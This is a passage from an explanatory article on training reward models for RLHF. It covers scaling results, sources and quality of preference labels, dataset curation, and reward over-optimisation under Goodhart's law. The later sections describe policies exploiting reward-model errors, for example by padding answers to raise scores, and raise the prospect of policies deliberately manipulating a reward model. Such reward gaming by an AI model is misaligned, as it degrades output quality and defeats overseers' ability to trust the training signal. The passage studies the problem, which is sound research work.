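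The safety tests fit none of these patterns. On one test of harmlessness, the loss fell for the smallest network, levelled off for the middle one and rose for the largest. This seems to be partly because the largest network became more likely to treat innocent questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, as suspect.

### The sudden drop in loss

After about 12.6 million comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter network's training loss fell abruptly while its gradients spiked. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the network had learned a more general way to represent preferences.

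One jump in one run is weak evidence for that. The jump came around update 1,260 of 1,536, and a change in the mix of questions at that point could have had a similar effect. Repeating the run with the comparisons in a different order would help show which explanation is right. The researchers also fine-tuned checkpoints from 5, 10 and 15 million comparisons, and much of the benefit had already appeared at 5 million, well before the jump.

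### Does style explain the flat curves?

The researchers attribute the results on subjective tests mainly to style. People tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting, and a network can exploit this early in training. On held-out StackExchange pairs, the network soon ranked 82% correctly when the longer answer had won but only 57% when the shorter one had. Nearly all later improvement came on pairs where the shorter answer had won. The network's choices also became less correlated with length as its size and training data grew. A network that has learned to ignore length will lose points on a test whose labellers favour longer answers.

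To check this, Wang and colleagues fitted a correction to each subjective test:

$$R = a\,D + b \cdot Z,$$

where $D$ is the gap between the two scores and $Z$ holds the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold passages. The fit chooses $a$ and $b$ to predict the labels as well as possible, so every network gets the benefit of the labellers' taste in style whether or not its own scores reflect it.

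After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter network did better than the 7-billion-parameter one, except on GPT-4's labels, where it was still slightly behind. So style had been hiding some of the benefit of size. Style doesn't explain why more data failed to help, because those curves stayed flat after the correction. On the labels from trained annotators, the correction changed almost nothing, yet more data hadn't lowered the loss there either. Overconfidence is also an unlikely explanation, since the fitted weight $a$ shrinks all the gaps if they are too large. The researchers leave the question open.

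Some test labels are wrong. In one Chatbot Arena example, the user asks whether $a+c$ must divide $b+d$ if $a$ divides $b$ and $c$ divides $d$. It need not, since 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13. The voter preferred an answer that claimed to prove the false statement. WorldPM scored that answer −1.84 and the correct one 0.76, which counts as an error on the test.

The flat curves also depend on the judge. Wang and colleagues used their reward models to pick the best of 256 answers to each prompt and had automated judges rate the picks. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving up to about 10 million training comparisons. On AlpacaEval, whose judge has no such instructions and favours longer answers, the largest network did best after only 600,000. Subjective evaluations therefore measure different preferences, and training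 on forum votes helps a reward model match some of them better than others.

### Forum votes as a starting point

Forum training is more useful as a first stage. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned networks on three sets of more direct comparisons, starting either from WorldPM or from the ordinary language model. For the 72-billion-parameter network, accuracy without and with the forum stage was as follows, after a correction for style:

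| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Misleading answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |

The forum stage helps most when direct comparisons are scarce, and with 800,000 of them it adds little outside mathematics. It also doesn't replace direct comparisons. On Chatbot Arena votes, training on 15 million forum pairs and then 7,000 direct comparisons gave 66.7% accuracy, while training on 800,000 direct comparisons alone gave 68.1%.

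These experiments also allow a rough check of the rates from 2020. Without the forum stage, going from 7 to 72 billion parameters added between 1.4 and 2.0 points on Chatbot Arena votes, while 1.8 points per doubling would give about six. Going from 7,000 to 800,000 comparisons added about three points, while 1.1 per doubling would give seven and a half. The 2020 rates are therefore a poor guide to unfamiliar tests. These results don't refute them, because the three datasets differ in more than size and Stiennon and colleagues tested on comparisons much closer to their training data. Model size can matter far more where answers are right or wrong. With 800,000 comparisons, the larger network scored 87.8% on RM-Bench mathematics and the smaller one 76.6%.

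### Learning to tell language models apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, avoid the shortage of labels by changing the training target. Their network, POLAR, reads a prompt, a reference answer and a candidate answer. It learns to give a higher score when the same language model wrote both. If one model wrote $A_1$ and $A_2$ and another wrote $B$, the loss is

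$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, A_1, A_2) - r(x, A_1, B)\big).$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, but with labels based on which model wrote each answer instead of which answer was preferred. Nobody has to judge the answers, so only the cost of generating text limits the amount of training data. The researchers sampled from 184 models and training checkpoints.

A short second stage trains the network on human preferences. It uses 150,000 examples, each with three answers that annotators ranked. The best answer serves as the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best above the worst. This stage raised the share of preferences that the 1.8-billion-parameter version predicted correctly from 66.3% to 74.0%.

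To look for a scaling law, Dou and colleagues trained five networks of 50 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 54 billion tokens. For $N$ parameters and training computation $C$, they fitted

$$L = 0.9\,N^{-0.0425}, \qquad L = 2.4\,C^{-0.0342}.$$

The first formula gives a loss of about 0.42 for the smallest network and 0.37 for the largest. Each doubling of size cuts the loss by 2.9%, compared with 5% for Kaplan's language models. Both curves fit the measurements closely, with an $R^2$ of about 0.99.

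The fit covers only a twentyfold range of sizes and has no floor, though one must exist because different models sometimes write the same thing. More importantly, it describes how well a network recognises authorship, for which the labels are always correct. Preference labels are often wrong, so a smooth curve for authorship doesn't imply one for human preferences.

The released POLAR models have 1.8 and 7 billion parameters. On tests of human preference, the larger one beat a fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter WorldPM by 5.8 points on average. On science and technology questions, it scored 81.0%, while the best of the older reward models scored 54.8%. But POLAR has a large advantage in these tests, because it is given the top-ranked answer before it scores the other two. The researchers also tested the older models with and without this reference in the prompt and reported the better result,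 but those models weren't trained to use one.

Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against each of three 7-billion-parameter reward models. Over 20 tests, the policy averaged 59.7 with an ordinary reward model, 60.8 with one that used references, and 63.2 with one that also had the authorship stage. The new training target in the authorship stage therefore accounted for more of the gain than the references did.

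POLAR is small, but training it took a lot of compute. The authorship stage of the 7-billion-parameter version used 912 H800 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. That is almost 18 times the estimated 9,000 GPU-hours for WorldPM's largest network, and it excludes generating the 3.6 trillion tokens of training text. POLAR's small size saves compute later, when the model scores rollouts.

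The two POLAR versions are about equally accurate on the preference tests, but the larger one trained better policies, so accuracy alone would not have shown the benefit of the extra parameters. When Llama 3.1 8B was the policy, its average score was 52.7 after training with the smaller version and 56.3 with the larger.

### The limit set by disagreement

Static accuracy can't reach 100% when people disagree about the answers, and labellers' agreement with one another gives an idea of the limit. Suppose every comparison is equally difficult and each labeller sides with the majority with probability $q$. Two labellers then agree with probability

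$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

InstructGPT's labellers agreed about 73% of the time. If each labeller picks the more popular response with the same probability $q$ on every comparison, then $q$ is 0.84, and a perfect reward model would match 84% of individual labels. If instead some comparisons are unanimous and the rest are coin tosses, the limit is 73%. The real limit should lie between these two figures. For Anthropic's chatbot comparisons, Wang, He and colleagues cite agreement of about 63%, which gives a limit between 63% and 75%.

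The limit on accuracy depends on what labellers are asked to judge. In MultiPref, a dataset where several people judged each pair of answers, Wang, He and colleagues found that labellers took opposite sides on overall quality in 46% of comparisons. When judging which answer was less harmful, they were fully consistent 87% of the time. A larger network can learn how often people disagree, but it can't predict which answer a particular person will prefer without knowing something about them.

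Disagreement doesn't fully explain WorldPM's flat curves, though. A 7-billion-parameter network trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs matched 62.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, while the best model in the comparison by Wang, He and colleagues matched 70.6%, so there was still room to improve. Forum voters and Chatbot Arena voters probably want somewhat different things, so getting better at predicting forum votes won't necessarily make a model better at predicting Chatbot Arena votes.

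Random mistakes in the training labels are less of a problem because they tend to cancel out. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), 33.6% of 300,000 labels differed from the correct ones, and the policy's gain still grew with the number of comparisons along a similar curve.

Random mistakes in votes are hard to tell from real differences in taste. Wang and colleagues had a strong 72-billion-parameter reward model score forum pairs, then dropped those where its scores disagreed with the votes. Training on the remaining pairs raised accuracy on PPE's checkable questions from 63.2% to 65.1% but made no difference on Chatbot Arena votes. A model trained only on the dropped pairs was right just 20% of the time on RewardBench, far below chance. They conclude that the dropped votes express genuine preferences rather than noise.

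The experiment doesn't support that conclusion. The dropped pairs are by definition those where the votes contradict the 72-billion-parameter model, so a network trained on them will learn the reverse of that model's rankings, even if every vote was random.

### No rule for dividing the computation

Researchers have published estimates of how best to split a language model's training computation, $C$, between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters grows as $C^{0.73}$ and the best amount of data as $C^{0.27}$, so with ten times the computation, the network should be about 5.4 times as large and trained on 1.9 times as much data. *Towards Scaling Law Analysis For Spatiotemporal Weather Data* (2026) recounts that later work, known as Chinchilla after its main model, found that the best split uses many more tokens per parameter.

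There is no public rule for how many training tokens a reward model needs per parameter, and the ratio has varied widely across large runs. WorldPM's 72-billion-parameter network was trained on about 0.4 tokens per parameter, while both POLAR versions were trained on more than 500. Their training targets differ so much that a developer can learn little from comparing the two figures. Dou and colleagues fitted rules for the learning rate and batch size, but their scaling law for model size assumes plentiful data.

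That assumption rarely holds for human comparisons. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that when training data is limited, the best model size stops growing, because past a certain point the harm from overfitting outweighs the benefit of extra parameters. The result is not about reward models, but it may apply to them because they are usually very large for the number of labels available.

A rule based on training computation alone would also leave out the computation needed to score rollouts, so the best reward model size depends on how many rollouts the team expects to run. It also depends on the task. The evidence for using a larger network is good if the policy will write code or proofs, but weak if the aim is to match the taste of a particular group of people. For now, a team has to train reward models of two or three sizes on its own comparisons and see which one trains the best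 policy.

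## Where millions of comparisons come from and how their quality matters

Collecting comparisons can take far longer than training on them. By the earlier estimate, training WorldPM's largest network took about six days on 64 GPUs. For Skywork-Reward-V2, Liu and colleagues had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who together labelled 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week. At that rate, labelling the 26 million comparisons in the final dataset would have taken about 200 years. At an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, the labels would have cost 2.6 to 18 million dollars.

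Comparisons also go out of date. In the Manning edition of the RLHF textbook, Lambert points out that they should cover answers from the model being trained, so an old dataset becomes less suitable as that model changes.

Developers therefore also use votes from public websites, labels from other language models and ordinary web text. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimates from list prices that a GPT-4o label costs 0.1 to 0.4 cents, on the order of a hundredth of the price of a human label.

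| Source | Example | Cost per label | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired annotators | HelpSteer3: 40,000 comparisons | 10–70 cents | the guidelines and the annotators' habits |
| Public voting | Chatbot Arena: 100,000 votes | free once the site is running | style and the voters' tastes |
| Other models | UltraFeedback: 340,000 comparisons | 0.1–0.4 cents | the labelling model's tastes and mistakes |
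| Web text | about 220,000 comparisons from 7,200 passages | none | favours whatever the page contains next |

### Hired annotators

NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are among the best-documented examples of paid labelling. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), three to five people rated each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

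The researchers then kept the three closest judgements of each pair. They dropped the 10% of pairs where even these were far apart, and another 22% where the judgements averaged out to a tie. This raised kappa to 0.88 and left 7,118 comparisons, each of which had taken roughly four to seven human judgements.

The filtering removes disagreement by design, so the higher kappa measures agreement among the remaining labels rather than the reliability of the annotators. The same is true of the 0.89 that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report for *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Some of the dropped pairs may also have reflected real differences in taste.

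More than 6,400 annotators worked on HelpSteer3. Those who judged science answers needed a relevant degree, and those who judged code needed experience as software engineers. Wang, Zeng and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on different parts of the dataset:

| Part of the dataset | Comparisons collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (general, science and code) | 32,413 | 79.9 | 73.7 |
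| Other languages | 8,063 | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| Everything | 40,476 | 78.5 | 68.9 |

Training on all the data gave the worst result on both tests, probably because the two parts train the model to treat length differently. The English model scored a short correct answer above a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. For the multilingual model, the figure fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

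The code comparisons had a similar problem. Annotators had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, and a model trained only on their labels did poorly on tests that measure only correctness. The labels are still reasonable, since programmers care about readable code.

### Ratings or comparisons

The HelpSteer2 annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness from 0 to 4, so Wang, Bukharin and colleagues could compare training on ratings with training on comparisons, using the same prompts and answers. No earlier public dataset had allowed this. On RewardBench, a 70-billion-parameter network trained to predict the helpfulness ratings reached 93.0% accuracy, and one trained on the comparisons with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss reached 91.5%.

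The ordinary loss ignores how strongly the annotators preferred an answer. The researchers therefore multiplied it by the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1 for "slightly better" and 3 for "much better":

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

This raised the score to 92.7%. Training the network first on ratings and then on comparisons with this loss gave 93.7%. RewardBench has 2,985 questions, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance, and even a gap of 1.2 points is only weak evidence of a real difference. Ratings and comparisons therefore seem about equally useful, provided that the comparisons include the strength of preference.

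The two formats also contain somewhat different information. When two answers had equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. *ResponseRank* (2025) further supports using preference strength, since a method that did so on a different dataset matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons.

### Votes from the public

Liu and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each of about 40 public datasets. The model trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes predicted other Arena votes most accurately, at 69.4%, but averaged only 61.7% over seven tests. The model trained on HelpSteer3 reached 65.5% on the Arena votes and averaged 68.2%. Arena votes are therefore a poor choice for training a general reward model, though a good one for a team that wants to please Arena voters. WorldPM's forum votes had a similar limitation.

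### What labels from other models inherit

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. Wang, Zeng and colleagues list the drawbacks: GPT-4 scores only 86.0% on RewardBench, it tends to rate its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it more highly, and OpenAI's terms restrict some commercial uses of the data.

Tests can miss this kind of bias if their labels come from the same model as the training labels. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues compared their best reward model with an older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on the hardest chat questions in RewardBench. The Skywork model was at most 2.2 points ahead where people had supplied the correct answers, but 11 to 19 points ahead where GPT-4 had supplied them. The Skywork model's training data included GPT-4's judgements, so much of the larger lead probably came from agreement with GPT-4 rather than better judgement.

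Written instructions don't reliably remove a labelling model's biases. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma chose between answers according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight. The researchers could see this because their reward model adds up weighted scores for named behaviours, whereas an ordinary scalar model would have learned the same tendency without anyone noticing. They could fix it by forbidding weights with the wrong sign.

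Better labels would not fix every problem with reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, and traces them to the base models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the styles of particular language models still influenced their scores.

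### Why a million comparisons can carry little information

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, measured three properties of four public datasets: effective sample size, noise and information content.

Effective sample size concerns how much a reward model gains from seeing more of the same dataset. Extra data usually helped on held-out comparisons from the same source, though larger networks gained less from each doubling. On RewardBench, extra data often made no difference and sometimes lowered scores. Training on 10,000 comparisons from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, gave better RewardBench results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, an early collection of chatbot comparisons from Anthropic. Once a network has learned the patterns in a source, more comparisons from it add little new information.

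The researchers reversed labels at random to measure the effect of noise. With 30% reversed, reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy. The reversals mostly pushed predictions towards 50% without changing which answer scored higher. For example, if people prefer an answer 90% of the time and 30% of the labels are reversed, that answer still wins 66% of comparisons.

This robustness uses up data, however. For two nearly equal answers, reversing a share $p$ of the labels multiplies the information in each label about the gap between their scores by

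$$(1-2p)^2.$$

If 30% of labels are wrong, a million labels are worth about 160,000 clean ones. At 40%, they are worth only 40,000. These figures assume that the mistakes are random. If annotators consistently favour long answers, a larger dataset just makes the reward model learn that bias more reliably.

Information content is harder to measure. Shen and colleagues estimated it from the similarity of the two answers, on the theory that a model learns little from a choice between near-copies. HH-RLHF has many more near-copies than UltraFeedback. But when the researchers trained only on dissimilar pairs, only a network of 350 million parameters clearly benefited, and networks with a billion or more gained almost nothing.

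How the pairs are constructed may matter more. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) compares pairs of two random answers with pairs made from the best of 16 answers and a random one. With the best-of-16 method, 2,048 comparisons gave the same accuracy as 8,192 ordinary ones, but took twice as much computation to generate. A Skywork reward model picked the best answer in this experiment. If human labellers had to pick it, most of the saving might disappear.

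Developers can also deliberately make pairs difficult. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a reward model trained on just 82,000 comparisons, including both HelpSteer datasets. For some of the other comparisons, a weaker model wrote the good answer, and a stronger model wrote the bad one by responding to a slightly off-topic version of the prompt. This kept the bad answers from being too easy to spot.

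### Extending a small set of human labels

When Liu and colleagues combined all the public datasets, the resulting reward model averaged 68.9%, slightly below the 69.4% from the best single dataset and barely above the score from HelpSteer3 alone. They concluded that the existing comparisons needed sorting. Their pool contained 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, and over 99% of these included text written by language models.

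The sorting began with 80,000 comparisons. Annotators verified some of these to make a "gold" set. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers then repeated the following steps eight times:

1. They trained a reward model on comparisons with labels from language models and tested it on the gold set.
2. For each gold comparison, they retrieved similar ones from the pool. If the reward model gave the correct answer a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less, they retrieved eight. Otherwise they retrieved $8(1-p)$, rounded up, so a fairly confident correct prediction of 0.8 led to only two.
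3. Several language models labelled the new comparisons by vote. Their prompts included similar comparisons that people had already labelled.
4. Annotators verified more comparisons for the gold set.

This produced about a million comparisons. The researchers processed the rest of the pool without further human labelling. If the best reward model so far agreed with a comparison's existing label, the comparison needed no new one. Language models judged the comparisons where it disagreed. A second reward model, trained only on human-verified comparisons, provided another check. In the end, 26 million comparisons remained.

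An experiment with an earlier pool of 16 million shows how much the human labels contributed. These are average test scores:

| Treatment of the data | Starting set | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by models alone | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| The same, plus rejected comparisons with their labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Adding another 12 million uncurated comparisons brought almost no improvement, whereas adding 12 million curated ones brought the largest gains of the whole process. People later checked a sample of the reversed labels and agreed with 92% of the reversals, so many of the public labels were wrong.

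Human labelling helped much more when the annotators had tools. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points, which is within the 0.6-point difference that already existed between the sets of comparisons. Annotators who also had search engines, language models and guidelines for each comparison improved it by 3.2 points.

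The annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and skipped those they couldn't decide. This suits the public tests, whose answers are mostly clear-cut, but helps less with matters of taste. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may miss minority preferences.

### A small model that beats a large one

The finished reward models did very well for their size:

| Reward model | Parameters | Average over seven tests |
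|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron (older) | 70 billion | 71.6 |
| INF-ORM (older) | 70 billion | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 |
| | 1.7 billion | 75.2 |
| | 4 billion | 77.8 |
| | 8 billion | 79.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 on Llama 3 | 1 billion | 72.3 |
| | 3 billion | 77.1 |
| | 8 billion | 85.8 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat INF-ORM, which is about forty times its size, on five of the seven tests. In an early run, an 8-billion-parameter model overtook INF-ORM's average after only 290,000 curated comparisons. Better data can evidently make up for a large difference in size. It also seems to help policy training. An 8-billion-parameter policy averaged 34.4 on four chat tests when trained against the older 27-billion-parameter Skywork model, and 38.2 when trained against the new 4-billion-parameter one.

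Size still seems to matter. The Skywork models all learned from the same comparisons, and the largest in each family did best. The Llama versions gained 8.7 points between 3 and 8 billion parameters, more than between 1 and 3 billion. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same data would settle the question, but nobody has published one.

The labels used to train the small models came partly from Claude, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and other models far bigger than 8 billion parameters. As with POLAR, the team does more computation in advance and less when scoring rollouts.

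Reasoning models also kept an advantage on some questions. On JudgeBench, the best 8-billion-parameter model in the table, a Skywork model, scored 80.0%, while OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% at its highest effort setting. On the coding questions, o3-mini led by 100% to 78.6%, but the Skywork model was ahead on general knowledge.

### Comparisons without anyone's preference

Fan and colleagues train a reward model without any labels. They cut mathematical web pages into passages of 1,536 tokens and split each passage into a beginning of 512 tokens and an ending of 1,024. The reward model learns to score the true ending above the endings of other passages in the same batch. For example, one beginning might contain a problem about finding the height of a room 24 feet wide and 48 feet long, with a diagonal of 56 feet. The ending that works out the answer, 16 feet, counts as preferred,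 and an ending about rays of light from another passage counts as rejected.

A batch of 32 passages gives 32 × 31 = 992 comparisons, so 11 million tokens of text yield about 220,000 comparisons. Because the network processes every beginning with every ending, it processes about 350 million tokens in total, which is still about 1% of what WorldPM's networks processed.

This training raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's score on RewardBench 2 by up to 7.7 points, with gains of 16.1 points on mathematics and 5.4 on safety. But the starting point was very low: the same network with a random output layer scores about 26%, and training brought it to 36.2%. The Skywork model of the same size scores 74.7%. The best model trained on web text, built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reached 57.0%. The reported gains are also somewhat inflated because they were measured at peaks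 along the training run.

Fan and colleagues then used the 7-billion-parameter model as the reward for training two policies with GRPO. As a control, they used the same network with a random output layer and no reward training. The table gives accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems:

| Reward model | 3B policy, MATH | 3B policy, GSM8K | 8B policy, MATH | 8B policy, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
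| No policy training | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Random output layer | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Web text | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

The web-text model looks competitive with Skywork, but the control, which has a random output layer, is nearly as good. On MATH, the smaller policy improved by 15.2 points with the web-text model and by 13.1 with the control. Much of the gain may have come from something simple, such as learning to finish within the 512-token limit, which even an arbitrary score might encourage. The web text itself added between 0.7 and 2.1 points in the four tests, a consistent but small gain measured in single runs.

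The model has learned to recognise whether an ending belongs with a beginning, which helps it judge answers because an irrelevant or illogical answer fits its question badly. How much this training helps depends heavily on which wrong endings the model sees. When the researchers split passages only between sentences instead of anywhere, the gain on RewardBench 2 fell from 7.7 points to 0.8. They think splitting anywhere leaves more passages from the same page in a batch, so the wrong endings are on the right topic and harder to reject.

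No comparison in this training pairs a polite answer with a rude one, or an honest answer with flattery. If the reward model can tell these apart, it probably learned to before this training. The 7-billion-parameter version started from a model already tuned to follow instructions, so the process still relied on some human supervision. The method also treats whatever comes next on a page as the better answer, so it ranks a confident mistake above a correct passage from elsewhere.

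## What happens when a policy is optimised against an imperfect reward model

A reward model's static accuracy is usually measured on answers from models that never trained against it. During reinforcement learning, the policy moves towards whichever answers score highest. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and training makes both kinds more likely.

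Suppose a reward model slightly overrates length. Every 100 words of padding make an answer 0.04 points worse to readers but raise its reward score by 0.02 points. In a test pair where one answer has 50 more words of padding, the error in the score difference is 0.03 points, which changes the predicted preference by less than one percentage point, so a test set would hardly show it. A policy that learns to add 1,000 words of padding gains 0.2 points of score and loses 0.4 points of quality, and the next 1,000 words have the same effect. The reward model might have learned to favour length from short answers, among which the longer ones really were better.

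Over-optimisation is the stage at which the reward model's score still rises while the quality of the policy's outputs falls. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Finding the point where quality starts to fall would take many human judgements, because people would have to assess the policy repeatedly during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project. They treated its scores as the truth and called it the gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the answer with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters,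 on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for testing.

They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose to a peak and then fell.

One of their prompts was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. These are some of the answers that a proxy with 12 million parameters picked as N grew:

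| N | Answer with the highest proxy score | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer had appeared by N = 10, but later samples included wrong answers that the proxy scored higher. Scores for single prompts are erratic, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many prompts. The gold model also makes mistakes, since it scores the pothole above the sponge. This kind of experiment can't detect them, because the gold score is treated as correct by definition.

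### The distance from the starting policy

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. They measured the divergence in nats, the unit that comes from using natural logarithms. For best-of-N they used a formula:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

To derive the KL divergence, let $u$ be the share of the policy's possible answers that score below a given answer. A single sample is equally likely to land at any $u$ between 0 and 1. Keeping the best of $N$ samples multiplies the probability density at $u$ by $Nu^{N-1}$. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ over the answers kept. The average of $\log u$ over those answers is $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

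For $N = 16$ the formula gives 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84 nats, so $d$ is about 1.35. The divergence grows very slowly after that, reaching 5.9 nats at 1,000 samples and 10 nats at 60,000.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula gives an upper bound on the divergence, and that the true value is sometimes lower. If a policy can give only two answers, each with probability one half, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $N$ is. The formula is nearly exact when the policy is unlikely to repeat an answer among its $N$ samples, which is normally true of answers longer than a few words.

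### Two curves for the gold score

Different curves fitted the two methods best:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $R$ is the gain in average gold score, $\alpha$ sets how fast it rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how soon it turns down. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ and then correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$, which makes the curve more convincing than one fitted afterwards. The reinforcement learning curve can't be accurate very close to the start, because its slope there would be infinite.

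For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. With invented values of 0.5 for $\alpha$ and 0.1 for $\beta$, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, with a gain of 0.63. Reaching it takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. If a better reward model halved $\beta$, the peak would move to $d = 5$ with a gain of 1.25, but reaching it would take around 200 billion samples. With a good enough reward model, best-of-N therefore requires too much computation to be practical long before it over-optimises.

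In the curve for reinforcement learning, the peak comes at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so it depends even more strongly on $\beta$. As the proxies grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of their parameter count, while $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant. In these experiments, a larger reward model did little to speed up the early gains from reinforcement learning, but it let the policy train for longer before the gold score fell.

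Gao and colleagues explain the two coefficients by two kinds of error. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed. Among answers whose proxy score is $g$ above average, the gold score is then higher than average by

$$g \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

on average. If the noise has half the standard deviation of the gold score, 80% of any lead is real. Noise of this kind wastes some of the optimisation and lowers $\alpha$, but the gold score never falls. A fall requires errors that get worse as the policy's answers become less like the training data, as in the padding example, and the researchers attribute $\beta$ mainly to these.

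Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to over-optimise, so a KL budget that suits one method would be wrong for the other. This is because best-of-N only selects among answers that the starting policy already gives, whereas each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy from the previous step, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. At equal proxy scores, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher gold peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same logarithmic curve also fits direct preference optimisation.

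### The effects of data and policy size

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance. Averaged over sizes, proxies trained once on 2,000 comparisons had a loss of 0.686, where guessing gives 0.693. Four passes over the same comparisons lowered the loss only to 0.684, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data improved every proxy, and larger proxies generally improved faster.

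Larger proxies did not need noticeably less data to get past the threshold, although Gao and colleagues mention that other experiments at OpenAI contradicted this. The threshold of 2,000 comparisons therefore reflects their setup more than a general minimum. They also found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimisation, whether that loss came from size or data.

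Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model's errors noticeably sooner. The gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the researchers expected that their curves might not hold for policies capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model.

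### What policies learn from the errors

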